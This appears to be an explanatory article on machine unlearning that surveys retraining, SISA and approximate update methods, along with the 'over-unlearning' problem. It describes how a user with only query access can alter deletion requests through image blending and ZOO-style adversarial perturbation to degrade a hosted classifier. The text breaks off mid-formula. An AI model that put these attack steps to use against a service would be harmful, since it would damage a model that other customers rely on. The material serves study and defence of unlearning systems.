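# Over-unlearning: how deletion requests can damage a machine-learning model's accuracy

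## What is machine unlearning, and how could it be offered as a service?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if its developer had never used certain training data, usually at the request of the person who supplied the data. Research on the subject dates from about 2015, and the methods range from retraining the whole model to making a single small correction to its parameters. The quick corrections are imprecise and can remove more than was requested, making the model less accurate on inputs nobody asked it to forget. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this over-unlearning in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* and show that a user can cause it on purpose by tampering with the samples submitted for deletion.

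### Why deleting the record is not enough

Many of the experiments on over-unlearning concern image classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list: airplane, cat, ship and so on. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. What the function computes depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written together as $\theta$. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe the usual way of setting them. The developer starts from random values, feeds in a labelled example and computes the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label. (For classifiers this is normally the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class.) The gradient of the loss is the direction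 in which a change of parameters would raise the loss fastest, and the developer moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta)$$

Here $z$ is a sample, consisting of an input $x$ and its label $y$; $\ell$ is the loss; and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training repeats this step many times over the whole training set. The developer then measures accuracy on a test set of labelled samples not used in training.

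The finished parameters result from all those training steps, and the deployed model uses only the parameters. If the developer deletes one photograph from the database, future training runs will not include it, but the existing parameters do not change. In their survey *Machine Unlearning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call such a deletion "relatively meaningless" on its own because the model retains the patterns it learned from the data.

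Subtracting the photograph's contribution is difficult. Each training step starts where the previous one ended, so an early sample influences every later step, including those on other people's data. Training is also partly random. The software draws small random batches and often runs parallel processes whose order varies, so two runs on identical data can end with different parameters. Bourtoule and colleagues knew of no way to measure one sample's effect on the parameters of a deep network, and the methods below that avoid retraining all rely on estimates.

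People want data removed for several reasons. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right to have organisations erase their personal data, often called the "right to be forgotten". California's Consumer Privacy Act contains a similar right. How far either right applies to a trained model is a separate legal question. Other reasons include copyright and errors in the data. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, mention outdated or incorrect data in healthcare and navigation, where a model that still depends on them may be unsafe. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, add credit card numbers and passwords that enter the training data by accident, and the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up and repeated anti-semitic content. When the data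 are faulty, the provider will often decide what to remove. The security problem starts when people exercise a right over their own data, because they then choose what to remove.

The training set $D$ is all the data the developer trained on. The forget set $D_f$ contains the samples submitted for deletion, and the retain set $D_r$ contains the training samples that nobody has asked to delete. In an honest request, the forget set is part of the training set. An unlearning method takes the trained parameters $\theta^*$, the forget set, and sometimes the retain set, and returns new parameters $\theta_u$. The standard of success is the model the developer would have obtained by training on $D_r$ alone.

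### Exact unlearning

The most direct method is to produce that model by discarding the old one and training again without the forget set, which is exact unlearning. Because training involves chance, Bourtoule and colleagues define "exact" by probability distributions rather than identical parameters. Models that have been trained and then put through unlearning must have the same distribution as models whose training never included the data. Retraining trivially meets this definition, but a model trained on less data may be less accurate, particularly if the deleted samples were numerous or unusually representative of their class.

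The objection to retraining is the computing time it takes. Hu and colleagues cite 34 days on 1,024 Nvidia A100 processors for one training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A provider with a steady stream of deletion requests would have to repeat such a run each time or let the requests pile up. Retraining may also be impossible. Warnecke and colleagues point out that privacy rules can forbid a company from keeping the original data indefinitely, and that a system that learns continuously from its users may never have stored all of it.

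Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for deletion with a scheme named SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer splits the training set into $S$ separate shards and trains one model on each independently. The final prediction is the majority vote of the models. Each sample influences only one model, so deleting it requires retraining only that model, on a small part of the data. To reduce retraining further, the developer divides each shard into $R$ slices, adds them to the training one at a time and saves the parameters before each addition. To delete a sample from the thirtieth slice, the developer restores the parameters saved just before that slice was added and retrains from there. For a single request, SISA reduces retraining by a factor of $(R+1)S/2$ in the best case.

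Measured savings are far smaller, mainly because the measurements cover several requests at once. For 20 shards of 50 slices, the formula gives a factor of 510. With that setup, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both datasets. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. It fell this far because each of the separate models had seen too few examples per class. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points.

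Sharding also loses its advantage as deletion requests accumulate. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at about three requests per shard, and Warnecke and colleagues calculate that with 20 shards, deleting 150 samples is enough to affect every shard. The developer must choose SISA before training begins and keep the training data afterwards. Researchers still build on SISA. For example, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts it to remove an entire class from an image classifier without retraining the whole model.

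### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning leaves the trained model in place and adjusts $\theta^*$ directly, in the hope of landing near the point that retraining would have reached. The simplest such method is gradient ascent, which is training with the sign reversed:

$$\theta_u = \theta^* + \eta\,\nabla L_f(\theta^*)$$

$L_f$ is the loss on the forget set. The step increases this loss, so the model gets worse at predicting the labels of the samples it should forget. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as one of the most popular unlearning algorithms and reports that it served as a baseline in a 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the paper's experiments, which use forget sets of 10 to 100 images, the entire deletion takes a single step. The method's weakness is that the model uses the same parameters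 to recognise one airplane as it does to recognise the others, but the rule has no term for the others. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so the rule provides no stopping point.

Two variants add the missing term. Both go on training the model for a short while with a combined objective, and both need the retain set. One minimises

$$-L_f + L_r$$

where $L_r$ is the loss on the retain set, so that ordinary training holds down the errors on the remaining data while the error on the forget set goes up. The other minimises

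$$-L_f + \mathrm{KL}_r$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_r$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In this case it compares the outputs of the new model with those of the original model on samples from the retain set. The first variant ties the model to the correct labels. The second ties it to its own earlier answers, mistakes included.

Warnecke and colleagues overwrite the data instead of only removing it. For each sample $z$ in the forget set the provider makes a perturbed copy $\tilde z$ without the unwanted content, for instance a text in which random digits take the place of a credit card number. Their first-order update then replaces the gradients of the originals with those of the copies:

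$$\theta_u = \theta^* - \tau\Big(\sum \nabla \ell(\tilde z,\theta^*) - \sum \nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)\Big)$$

The first sum amounts to an ordinary training step on the copies. The second is gradient ascent on the originals, because the two minus signs cancel. If the provider supplies no copies, only the gradient ascent remains. The unlearning rate $\tau$ sets the strength of the change, and the provider has to tune it because too small a value leaves traces of the data behind. When Hu and colleagues apply the rule to photographs, the "copies" are pictures of random noise. Most of the attacks they report are on this unlearning method.

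The Newton step of Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, uses more information about the loss. Suppose that training has reached the lowest point of the total loss, where the gradients of all samples sum to zero. Take the forget set out of the sum and the remaining gradients no longer cancel: $\theta^*$ now lies on a slope, and the new lowest point is some distance away. How far depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian $H$, the matrix of its second derivatives, records. Multiplying the slope by the inverse of that matrix gives an estimate of the distance to travel:

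$$\theta_u = \theta^* + H^{-1}\sum_{z\in D_f}\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the loss on the retain set. This form leaves out Guo and colleagues' term for regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. Statisticians call the quantity added for a single sample its influence function. For least-squares regression, where the loss is quadratic, the step gives exactly the retrained model. Otherwise it is an approximation, and it takes a lot of computation because a model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. Warnecke and colleagues' similar second-order update took less than a second for a linear model of about 2,000 parameters. For a text model with 3.3 million, they had to approximate the inverse Hessian, which took under 30 seconds. For models with a strongly convex loss, such as logistic regression, both groups can turn their updates into certified unlearning,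 which gives a mathematical bound on how far the result can differ from a retrained model. The proofs do not extend to deep networks in general.

Relabelling with fine-tuning is cruder. The provider gives each sample in the forget set a wrong label $\tilde y$ at random and continues ordinary training on the result for a few iterations:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \sum_{(x,y)\in D_f} \ell\big((x,\tilde y),\theta\big)$$

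Afterwards the model tends to misclassify the samples, which can look like forgetting. Hu and colleagues include the method as a common baseline but warn that the parameters may still contain information about the samples.

### Unlearning in a hosted service

In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a company hosts a trained model that customers query over an interface instead of building or running their own. Hu and colleagues consider a service that also accepts deletion requests. They assume three parties: a developer, a server (the company that runs the service) and a user. The developer trains the model and has the training data and full knowledge of the model, but does not know in advance which data someone will want to withdraw. The developer gives the trained model to the server, and the two agree beforehand on an unlearning method. The server then controls the model but has no training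 data, only a test set for monitoring accuracy. The user contributed samples to the training set and still has them. To withdraw them, the user uploads the samples with their labels, and the server runs the agreed method.

White-box access means full knowledge of a model's parameters and architecture. The user, like any other customer, has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the parameters. In Hu and colleagues' study, the output is the complete list of class probabilities. Huang and colleagues use "black-box" for a broader kind of access. Their attacker can query the model's loss, and the attack procedure relies on the loss on the retain set after a trial deletion of each candidate forget set. The prediction interface that Hu and colleagues describe would not return that loss, so results under the two assumptions are not directly comparable.

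The three-party arrangement is an assumption. Hu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that contributors may not want a hosting company to store their data, and that a company can comply with data-protection law more easily if it stores none. But their closest industrial precedent, the User Deletion API of Google Analytics 4, deletes data from a cloud database, not from a model. Liu and colleagues wrote only that providers were working to integrate unlearning into their services.

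If one accepts the arrangement, the missing training data decide which methods the server can run.

| Method | Training data needed besides the forget set |
|---|---|
| Full retraining | The whole retain set |
| SISA | The rest of the affected shard, plus saved parameters |
| Gradient ascent | None |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set loss | Samples from the retain set |
| Gradient ascent with KL divergence | Samples from the retain set |
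| First-order update | None, as the server can make the perturbed copies itself |
| Newton step | The retain set, to compute the Hessian |
| Relabelling with fine-tuning | None |

That leaves gradient ascent, the first-order update and relabelling. For a small model, the developer could perhaps compute a Hessian in advance and send it to the server with the parameters, but for a deep network the matrix is too large to store. The developer could also retrain the model and send the server the new one. Hu and colleagues set this option aside because of the cost and delay. Their argument relies heavily on this economic judgement, because a developer willing to retrain from its own records would not need the user's upload.

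A request to delete a database record can consist of an account number, which the company uses to find and remove the record. An unlearning server without the training data cannot look up samples this way, so the user must upload them in full for the server to compute the gradients its update rules require. If the user uploads an image $x'$ with a label $y'$, gradient ascent changes the parameters by $\eta\,\nabla \ell((x',y'),\theta^*)$, whether or not the developer ever trained on that image. A user who edits an image before uploading it can therefore alter the update to a model that every other customer relies on. Huang and colleagues observe that unlearning methods assume the forget set lies inside the training set, and that researchers had rarely considered what could go wrong when it does not. A provider that keeps its training data could at least compare the upload with its records.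 The server in Hu and colleagues' arrangement has no such records, so its most feasible check is to measure accuracy on its test set after the parameters have changed.

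## What counts as over-unlearning?

Hu and colleagues define over-unlearning by comparing two models that a server could produce from the same trained model $\theta^*$. A user has contributed a forget set $D_f$ whose samples all belong to one class, A. In normal unlearning the user uploads $D_f$ unchanged, and the server's method returns $\theta_u$. A malicious user uploads an altered version, $D_f'$, and the same method returns $\theta_u'$. Let $\alpha_1$ be the accuracy of $\theta_u$ on the test images of class A, and $\alpha_2$ the accuracy of $\theta_u'$ on the same images. Over-unlearning has occurred if

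$$\alpha_2 < \alpha_1$$

In their example, a classifier that tells dogs from cats starts with 90% accuracy on dogs. An honest request to unlearn 10% of the dog training data lowers that accuracy to 88%. If the user alters the same samples and the same unlearning method then lowers accuracy to 80%, the total loss is ten percentage points. Two of those points are the normal effect of deletion, and the other eight are over-unlearning.

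Measured gaps can be much wider. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on airplanes was 87.8% before unlearning. It fell to 81.7% after an honest request covering 400 airplane images, and to about 29.5% after an altered one. Normal unlearning therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and the alteration lowered it by about another 52.

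The inequality sets no minimum size, so a loss of a tenth of a point would technically count. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a class accuracy near 80% has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. Comparing both models on the same images reduces that error, but some unlearning methods, such as relabelling, involve randomness, so their results vary between runs. A gap of about a point is weak evidence of over-unlearning unless it holds up across repeated runs.

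Damage can also reach classes that the user never submitted. Over-unlearning-I is Hu and colleagues' name for a loss of accuracy on class A, and Over-unlearning-II is their name for a loss on other classes. Their formal definition covers only class A, so checking for damage to another class, B, requires repeating the comparison on test images of B. The type depends on what the user adds to the samples. An alteration that makes airplanes harder to recognise mainly hurts accuracy on airplanes, while one that mixes in features of cats can hurt accuracy on cats.

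Accuracy on a class is the share of its images that the model labels correctly, so it doesn't capture the harm done when the model gives that label to other images. Suppose the server tests the dog-and-cat model on 100 dogs and 100 cats, and the model always labels 90 of the cats correctly. After the honest request, it also labels 12 dogs as cats, so 90 of its 102 "cat" answers are correct, or 88%. After the altered request, it labels 20 dogs as cats, and 82% of its "cat" answers are correct. Accuracy on cats is 90% in both cases, but a customer who relies on the answer "cat" is misled more often after the altered request.

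### The choice of baseline

Hu and colleagues use normal unlearning as the baseline to isolate the attacker's effect. Both runs use the same method and underlying samples, so any difference not due to chance must come from the attacker's alteration. Many other researchers use the retrained model as the baseline, so their measurements also include the errors the method makes on honest requests.

The same providers can rank in opposite orders under the two baselines. Suppose providers X and Y both start with 90% accuracy on dogs, and retraining without the deleted dog examples would give 89%. X uses a careful unlearning method and Y uses a crude one.

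| Accuracy on dogs (invented figures) | Provider X | Provider Y |
|---|---|---|
| After retraining | 89% | 89% |
| After an honest request | 88% | 70% |
| After an altered request | 80% | 68% |
| Loss relative to normal unlearning | 8 points | 2 points |
| Loss relative to retraining | 9 points | 21 points |

Compared with normal unlearning, an attack lowers X's accuracy by eight points and Y's by only two, so X has the larger problem. Y is far worse off when both are compared with retraining, but 19 of its 21 lost points come from the unlearning method and would have been lost after an honest request too. A provider needs the first comparison to assess how much damage an attacker can add, and the second to choose an unlearning method.

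Whether there was any excess loss at all can also depend on the baseline. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, deleted 90% of the couch images from CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. A model retrained without them recognised only 17.8% of the couches in the test set, because it had seen so few. A model unlearned by random relabelling recognised 26.0%. If an altered request had lowered that to 20%, the model would have over-unlearned by six points under Hu and colleagues' definition, but it would still have been more accurate on couches than the retrained model.

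Retraining is not a perfectly neutral standard either, because the result depends on how the researchers retrain. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) deleted a random 5,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Test accuracy was 89.87% for the original model and 85.91% for the retrained one, but the original had made 50 passes over its training data and the retrained model only 35, so some of the four-point fall may be due to shorter training. The retrained model classified 86.32% of the deleted images correctly, about the same as for other images it had never seen. Successful forgetting should therefore leave accuracy on the deleted images near that level, and an unlearning method that reduced it to zero would have gone too far.

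In the hosted service that Hu and colleagues describe, the server cannot compute either baseline, because it has no retain set and a malicious user does not upload the unaltered samples. It can measure the drop in accuracy on dogs from 90% to 80%, but not how much of that drop is over-unlearning.

### Over-unlearning without an attacker

Some researchers also use "over-unlearning" for damage that an honest request causes because the unlearning method is imprecise. Dolgova and Stich call this damage collateral forgetting, which distinguishes it from the effect of an attack. The term covers worse predictions on data that nobody deleted, when retraining without the deleted data would have preserved those predictions. In the dog example, the honest request lowered accuracy by two points. If retraining gave 89%, one of those points would be collateral forgetting and the other would be an unavoidable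 result of having less data.

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, use "over-unlearning" in the wider sense and propose a measure of it, OU@ε, for requests to remove an entire class. They expect the damage to be concentrated near the decision boundary, where the model's prediction switches from one class to another. Testing this directly would require retained images that resemble the forgotten class, which are hard to find and may be unavailable. They therefore make substitutes by altering each image in the forget set, changing every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ (0.03 in the main experiments), in three small steps that raise the original model's loss. The altered image $x'$ looks much the same but tends to lie close to the boundary or just across it.

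They then compare the two models' outputs on these images:

$$\mathrm{OU@}\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[D\big(\tilde p_{\theta^*}(x')\,\|\,p_{\theta_u}(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_{\theta_u}(x')$ is the unlearned model's list of class probabilities, and $\tilde p_{\theta^*}(x')$ is the original model's list with the forgotten class set to zero and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. $D$ is a divergence between the two. The evaluation uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose the original model gives an altered airplane image probabilities of 0.6 for airplane, 0.3 for bird and 0.1 for ship. Removing airplane and rescaling gives 0.75 for bird and 0.25 for ship. An unlearned model that outputs exactly those values scores zero, while one that swaps them scores about 0.13,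 using natural logarithms.

OU@ε needs no retained data, but because its baseline is the original model, even a retrained model can score as over-unlearned. In Ha and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment, which removes one class from a ResNet-18 (a common image network), the retrained model scores 0.2384 and random relabelling scores 0.1561, so by this measure relabelling is less destructive than retraining. Ha and colleagues accept this because they want to make a class unrecognisable while preserving the rest of the original model's knowledge, and they do not treat retraining as the ideal for that purpose. The measure does not carry over directly to a user who withdraws a few hundred airplane images, because the model should still recognise other airplanes and the mask would set their class to zero.

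To check the measure against real images, Ha and colleagues ranked the retained test images by closeness to the forgotten class. They measured closeness using embeddings, the vectors a network computes from an input just before classifying it. The nearest 2% are 180 images.

| Model | Accuracy on all retained test images | Accuracy on the nearest 2% | OU@ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 57.78% | – |
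| Retrained | 94.71% | 81.11% | 0.2384 |
| DELETE | 94.03% | 74.44% | 0.1216 |
| UNSC | 93.92% | 75.56% | 0.1575 |
| SalUn | 89.09% | 63.89% | 0.1664 |
| Boundary Shrink | 87.23% | 54.44% | 0.1435 |
| Gradient ascent | 81.37% | 37.78% | 0.3269 |

DELETE, UNSC, SalUn and Boundary Shrink are published unlearning methods. DELETE scores only 0.7 points below the retrained model across all retained test images but 6.7 points below it on the nearest 2%, so the overall figure does hide a local loss. The original model's low score on those images probably reflects confusion with the class that was still present. Removing that class should remove the confusion, and the retrained model classifies 81.11% of the images correctly. Whether SalUn counts as over-unlearning therefore depends on the baseline, since it scored 6 points above the original model but 17 below the retrained one. The 6-point gain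 amounts to only 11 images, so it is weak evidence.

OU@ε is only loosely related to accuracy on these nearby images. Gradient ascent has a high score and low accuracy on them, as expected if the score tracked lost accuracy. But UNSC scores slightly higher than Boundary Shrink and is 21 points more accurate on the nearest 2%, and the retrained model has one of the higher scores and is the most accurate of all. OU@ε is better understood as a measure of how much behaviour near the boundary has changed from the original model's than of how much accuracy has been lost.

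### Why similar data suffer most

Dolgova and Stich derive an explanation for linear regression with one deleted sample, $(x_f, y_f)$. Call the prediction minus the correct value the residual, $r$. A step of gradient ascent on the squared loss of the deleted sample multiplies its residual $r_f$ by the factor $g = 1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2$. The same step adds

$$2\eta\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle\, r_f$$

to the residual of any other sample $x_q$. The inner product $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$ records how far the two inputs point in the same direction, and for vectors of length one it equals their cosine similarity. If they are at right angles, the prediction for $x_q$ does not move.

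After $T$ steps, the expected squared error on a retained sample exceeds that of the retrained model by

$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2\, c\,\sigma^2 + O_p(1/n), \qquad c=\frac{(g^T-1)^2}{\|x_f\|^4}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data, $n$ is the number of training samples and the last term shrinks as $n$ grows. Because the similarity is squared, a sample with similarity 0.9 to the deleted one suffers nine times the excess error of a sample with similarity 0.3. The damage also grows quickly with the number of steps. For inputs of length one and a learning rate of 0.05, twenty steps do about thirteen times the damage of ten.

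The rule for a single step holds for any sample the server receives, including one the model never trained on, so it applies to both collateral forgetting and the attack. A trained model usually fits its own training data fairly well, so an honest upload starts with a small residual. If a user alters the sample so that the model fits it badly, the residual is larger, and the predictions for neighbouring samples move further in proportion. This follows from the algebra of the linear case and may not hold exactly for deep networks.

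Dolgova and Stich analyse random relabelling in logistic regression with more parameters than samples. Apart from a general shrinking of the parameters, how far the unlearned model departs from the retrained model on a retained sample depends on how much of that sample can be written as a combination of the deleted inputs. In the idealised limit, further training on the whole retain set restores the retrained model's predictions on the retained samples, but not on new inputs that resemble the deleted ones. A developer who checked only retained training data could therefore wrongly conclude that the damage was fully repaired.

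*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) had already given an informal version of this account. Its experiments compared forget sets whose embeddings had low, medium and high overlap, or "entanglement", with those of the retain set. Unlearning became harder as the overlap increased. The suggested reason is that when relabelling forces the model to give an image a wrong class, the model tends to give the same class to a close neighbour in the retain set.

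Adding the retain-set loss to gradient ascent does not always prevent the damage. According to *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025), dependence between the forget and retain data can make such combined methods fail even when the loss is convex, the easiest case for optimisation. A randomly chosen forget set, for example, has the same distribution as the rest of the data, so raising the model's error on it also raises the error on the rest. For logistic regression, the paper identifies forget-set sizes at which the combined method harms the model no matter how early the developer stops it.

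### How local is the damage in practice?

Dolgova and Stich first tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by deleting every 9. They ran the experiment ten times. With both gradient ascent and relabelling, the digits whose embeddings were closest to those of the 9s lost the most accuracy relative to retraining.

Their main experiment is closer to an ordinary deletion request because part of the class remains. They removed half of the 500 couch images from the CIFAR-100 training set, applied several unlearning methods to a ResNet-56 and averaged the results over five runs. One of the methods, Influence Unlearning, is related to the Newton step but approximates the inverse Hessian.

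| Accuracy | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Influence Unlearning | Random relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All retained training images | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 94.6% |
| Retained couches | 99.7% | 66.6% | 74.6% | 88.2% |
| Deleted couches | 47.4% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| All test images | 72.1% | 69.6% | 71.5% | 67.9% |
| Couches in the test set | 49.6% | 31.0% | 32.0% | 50.2% |

Gradient ascent forgot too little about the deleted couches, leaving accuracy on them 21 points above the retrained model's, and too much about the retained couches, where accuracy was 33 points below it. Accuracy on the two groups ended within two points of each other, so the method had barely distinguished the couches it was supposed to forget from those it was supposed to keep. Random relabelling spread the damage more widely, losing more accuracy than gradient ascent across all retained images but much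 less on the retained couches.

With 90% of the couch images deleted, Influence Unlearning kept 97.8% accuracy over all retained training images but only 17.6% on the 50 remaining couches, compared with 98.8% for the retrained model. It misclassified about 41 of those 50 couches and roughly a thousand of the other 49,500 retained images, or about one in fifty. The error rate was therefore much higher for couches, although most of the errors were on other images.

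The size of these losses partly reflects how Dolgova and Stich tuned the methods. Among settings that kept more than 90% accuracy on all retained images and more than 70% on retained images of the affected class, they chose the one with the lowest accuracy on the deleted images. This rule favours settings close to the 70% limit. Gradient ascent ended with accuracy between 57% and 72% on all six classes they tried, and a gentler setting would presumably have done less harm and left more of the deleted data in place. However, the tuning rule does not explain why results differed most from retraining in the groups of images most similar to the forget set, in both the test set and the retain set.

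Influence Unlearning's results varied far more between classes. Deleting half of the road images left accuracy on the remaining road images two points lower than retraining did, while deleting half of the oak tree images reduced accuracy on the rest to zero. Dolgova and Stich's proofs cover gradient ascent and relabelling, so they do not explain this method's results.

Two other groups included the local comparison in their evaluations in 2026. For each of 5,000 randomly deleted images, Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues found the retained image of the same class with the most similar embedding. Removing duplicates left 4,575 images, about 13% of the retain set, on which they could compare an unlearned model with the retrained one. In eleven experimental settings, they chose which parameters to change based on their importance for both the retained and the deleted data, which did less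 damage to these images than an existing method that used only the deleted data.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, divide the retain set into an "adjacent" part, which is closely related to the forget set, and a "remote" part. If a model that sorts the CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories has to forget one kind of object, the other kinds in the same category are adjacent and everything else is remote. Cheng and colleagues report accuracy on each part because an average over both can hide a loss on the adjacent one. Researchers have found related patterns in language models. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, report greater damage close to the forgotten knowledge, and Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *UPCORE*, report more damage when the forget set is more spread out.

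### What an average accuracy figure can hide

When there are many classes, a large drop in accuracy on one class barely changes overall accuracy. Each of CIFAR-100's 100 classes has 100 test images, so the 18.6-point drop that gradient ascent caused on couches lowers overall test accuracy by only 0.19 points. The retrained models in the same experiment varied by about that much from run to run. A provider watching only overall accuracy could not distinguish the loss of more than a third of its correctly recognised couches from ordinary variation.

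Overall accuracy can completely hide a loss on one class if accuracy on other classes rises. When Dolgova and Stich used Influence Unlearning to delete half of the apple images, the model's overall test accuracy was half a point higher than a retrained model's, but its accuracy on apples was 11.6 points lower.

Averages over the forget set can also mislead. Cheng and colleagues tried to repair the model's performance on the adjacent data while holding the average loss on the forget set steady. The average didn't change, but the loss fell almost to zero on some deleted images and rose on others. Accuracy on the forget set therefore climbed, as the model correctly classified images it was supposed to have forgotten.

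Checking accuracy class by class, as Hu and colleagues suggest, would reveal the damage to the couch and apple classes. It could still miss a loss limited to a few images within a class or spread across several classes, such as the 180 images that Ha and colleagues examined. A server could look for such images by ranking its own test images by similarity to the uploaded samples. But it would have only the original model for comparison, and measured against that model, SalUn's 17-point loss on those 180 images appears as a 6-point gain.

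## How can a user who can only query the model cause over-unlearning?

Hu and colleagues study an attacker who contributed training images, still has them, and has only black-box access to the model. The attacker alters these images using only the class probabilities that the trained model returns, so they don't need to know which unlearning method the server runs. They then upload the altered images as a deletion request, and the server damages the model by carrying it out.

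Hu and colleagues let the user hold at most half of the training images of one class. They trained on 80% of each standard training set and kept the rest for validation, which left 4,000 training images per class in CIFAR-10. The user withdraws 400 or 2,000 of these, which is 1% or 5% of all the training data. For CIFAR-100 and STL-10, the user withdraws 40 or 200 images. STL-10 contains larger photographs in ten classes, with only 4,000 training images in total in this setup.

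The user also wants the request to pass inspection. A server could look at the uploaded images or check whether the model predicts the submitted labels. Hu and colleagues therefore want altered images that look normal and have labels matching the model's predictions.

### What an altered image can change

In Warnecke and colleagues' first-order update, which most of the experiments use, the server computes every gradient at the original parameters $\theta^*$ and takes one step. If it overwrites the images with the same noise pictures and labels for an honest request and an altered one, their terms cancel when we subtract one update from the other:

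$$\theta_u' - \theta_u = \tau \sum \Big( \nabla \ell\big((x',y'),\theta^*\big) - \nabla \ell\big((x,y),\theta^*\big) \Big)$$

The sum is over the submitted samples, where $(x,y)$ is the original sample and $(x',y')$ is the altered version. So the attacker's whole contribution is the difference between two sets of gradients, multiplied by the unlearning rate $\tau$ that the server chose.

A classifier computes a score for each class, then converts the scores to probabilities. Under cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the score of class $i$ is $p_i - 1$ if $i$ is the submitted label and $p_i$ otherwise, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to that class. Gradient ascent therefore pushes down the score of the submitted label and pushes up each of the others in proportion to its current probability. If the submitted label is "airplane" and the model gives 99% to "airplane"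 and 1% to "bird", the gradients for those two scores are $-0.01$ and $0.01$. If the model gives 50% to each, they are $-0.5$ and $0.5$, fifty times as large. How far the parameters move also depends on the rest of the network, so fifty is only a rough guide, but it shows why a user might gain by uploading images that are hard for the model to classify.

### Blending

The simpler attack mixes each image with one from another class, for instance by laying a half-transparent cat over an airplane. Hu and colleagues expected the server to unlearn some of what the model had learned about cats along with the airplane, which would lower the model's accuracy on cats.

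They write the mixture as $\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x_b$, where $x_b$ is the added image, and call $\lambda$ the blending ratio. By that formula a higher ratio means less cat, yet they report that higher ratios make the cat more visible and the attack stronger. The technique comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, where the ratio is the share of the added picture, and Hu and colleagues' results make sense only if they used it that way too. Writing $\rho$ for that share,

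$$x' = (1-\rho)\,x + \rho\,x_b$$

On CIFAR-10, unlearning 400 airplane images with cats blended in lowered accuracy on cats by 0.7 percentage points more than normal unlearning at $\rho = 0.3$, and by 1.4 points more at $\rho = 0.5$. With 2,000 images, the losses were 2.8 and 8.1 points. The effect was much smaller for other added classes. With 2,000 images at $\rho = 0.3$, accuracy on birds, horses and ships fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, or one or two test images in a thousand. Hu and colleagues found no loss when they blended oranges into apples on CIFAR-100 or cats into airplanes on STL-10. In both cases, their conference slides show slightly higher accuracy on the added class than after normal unlearning, at least with a tenth of the class and an even blend.

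They concluded that blending works only on simple tasks, but they judged it mainly by the added class. Their figures for overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 show much more damage. With 400 images, blending lowered overall accuracy from 79.3% to 73.2%. Each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of the test images, so this 6.1-point loss is equivalent to losing 61 points on a single class. Cats account for no more than 1.4 of those 61 points, so the attack did serious harm, but almost entirely to classes other than the one the theory predicted.

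The labels may be the reason. To keep the request inconspicuous, the user submits whatever label the model predicts for the blend. If the model still predicts "airplane", gradient ascent lowers the score for "airplane" and raises the score for "cat", which should not make the model worse at recognising cats. Only blends that the model classifies as cats lower the score for "cat", and a blend classified as a bird would damage recognition of birds instead. This would also fit the slight gains on CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Accuracy on every class after blending would show whether this explanation is right, but Hu and colleagues report accuracy only for the added class and overall.

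Blending takes almost no effort, but it is easy to notice. At $\rho = 0.5$, the setting that produced the 8.1-point loss, a person looking at the upload would see the cat.

### Pushing

The second attack changes the images so slightly that a person is unlikely to notice. It is based on work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model misclassify them. Someone who knows the model's parameters can compute these pixel changes directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, showed how to find them using only queries, and Hu and colleagues adapt their method.

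Suppose the original image $x$ belongs to class A. The method searches for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x')$$

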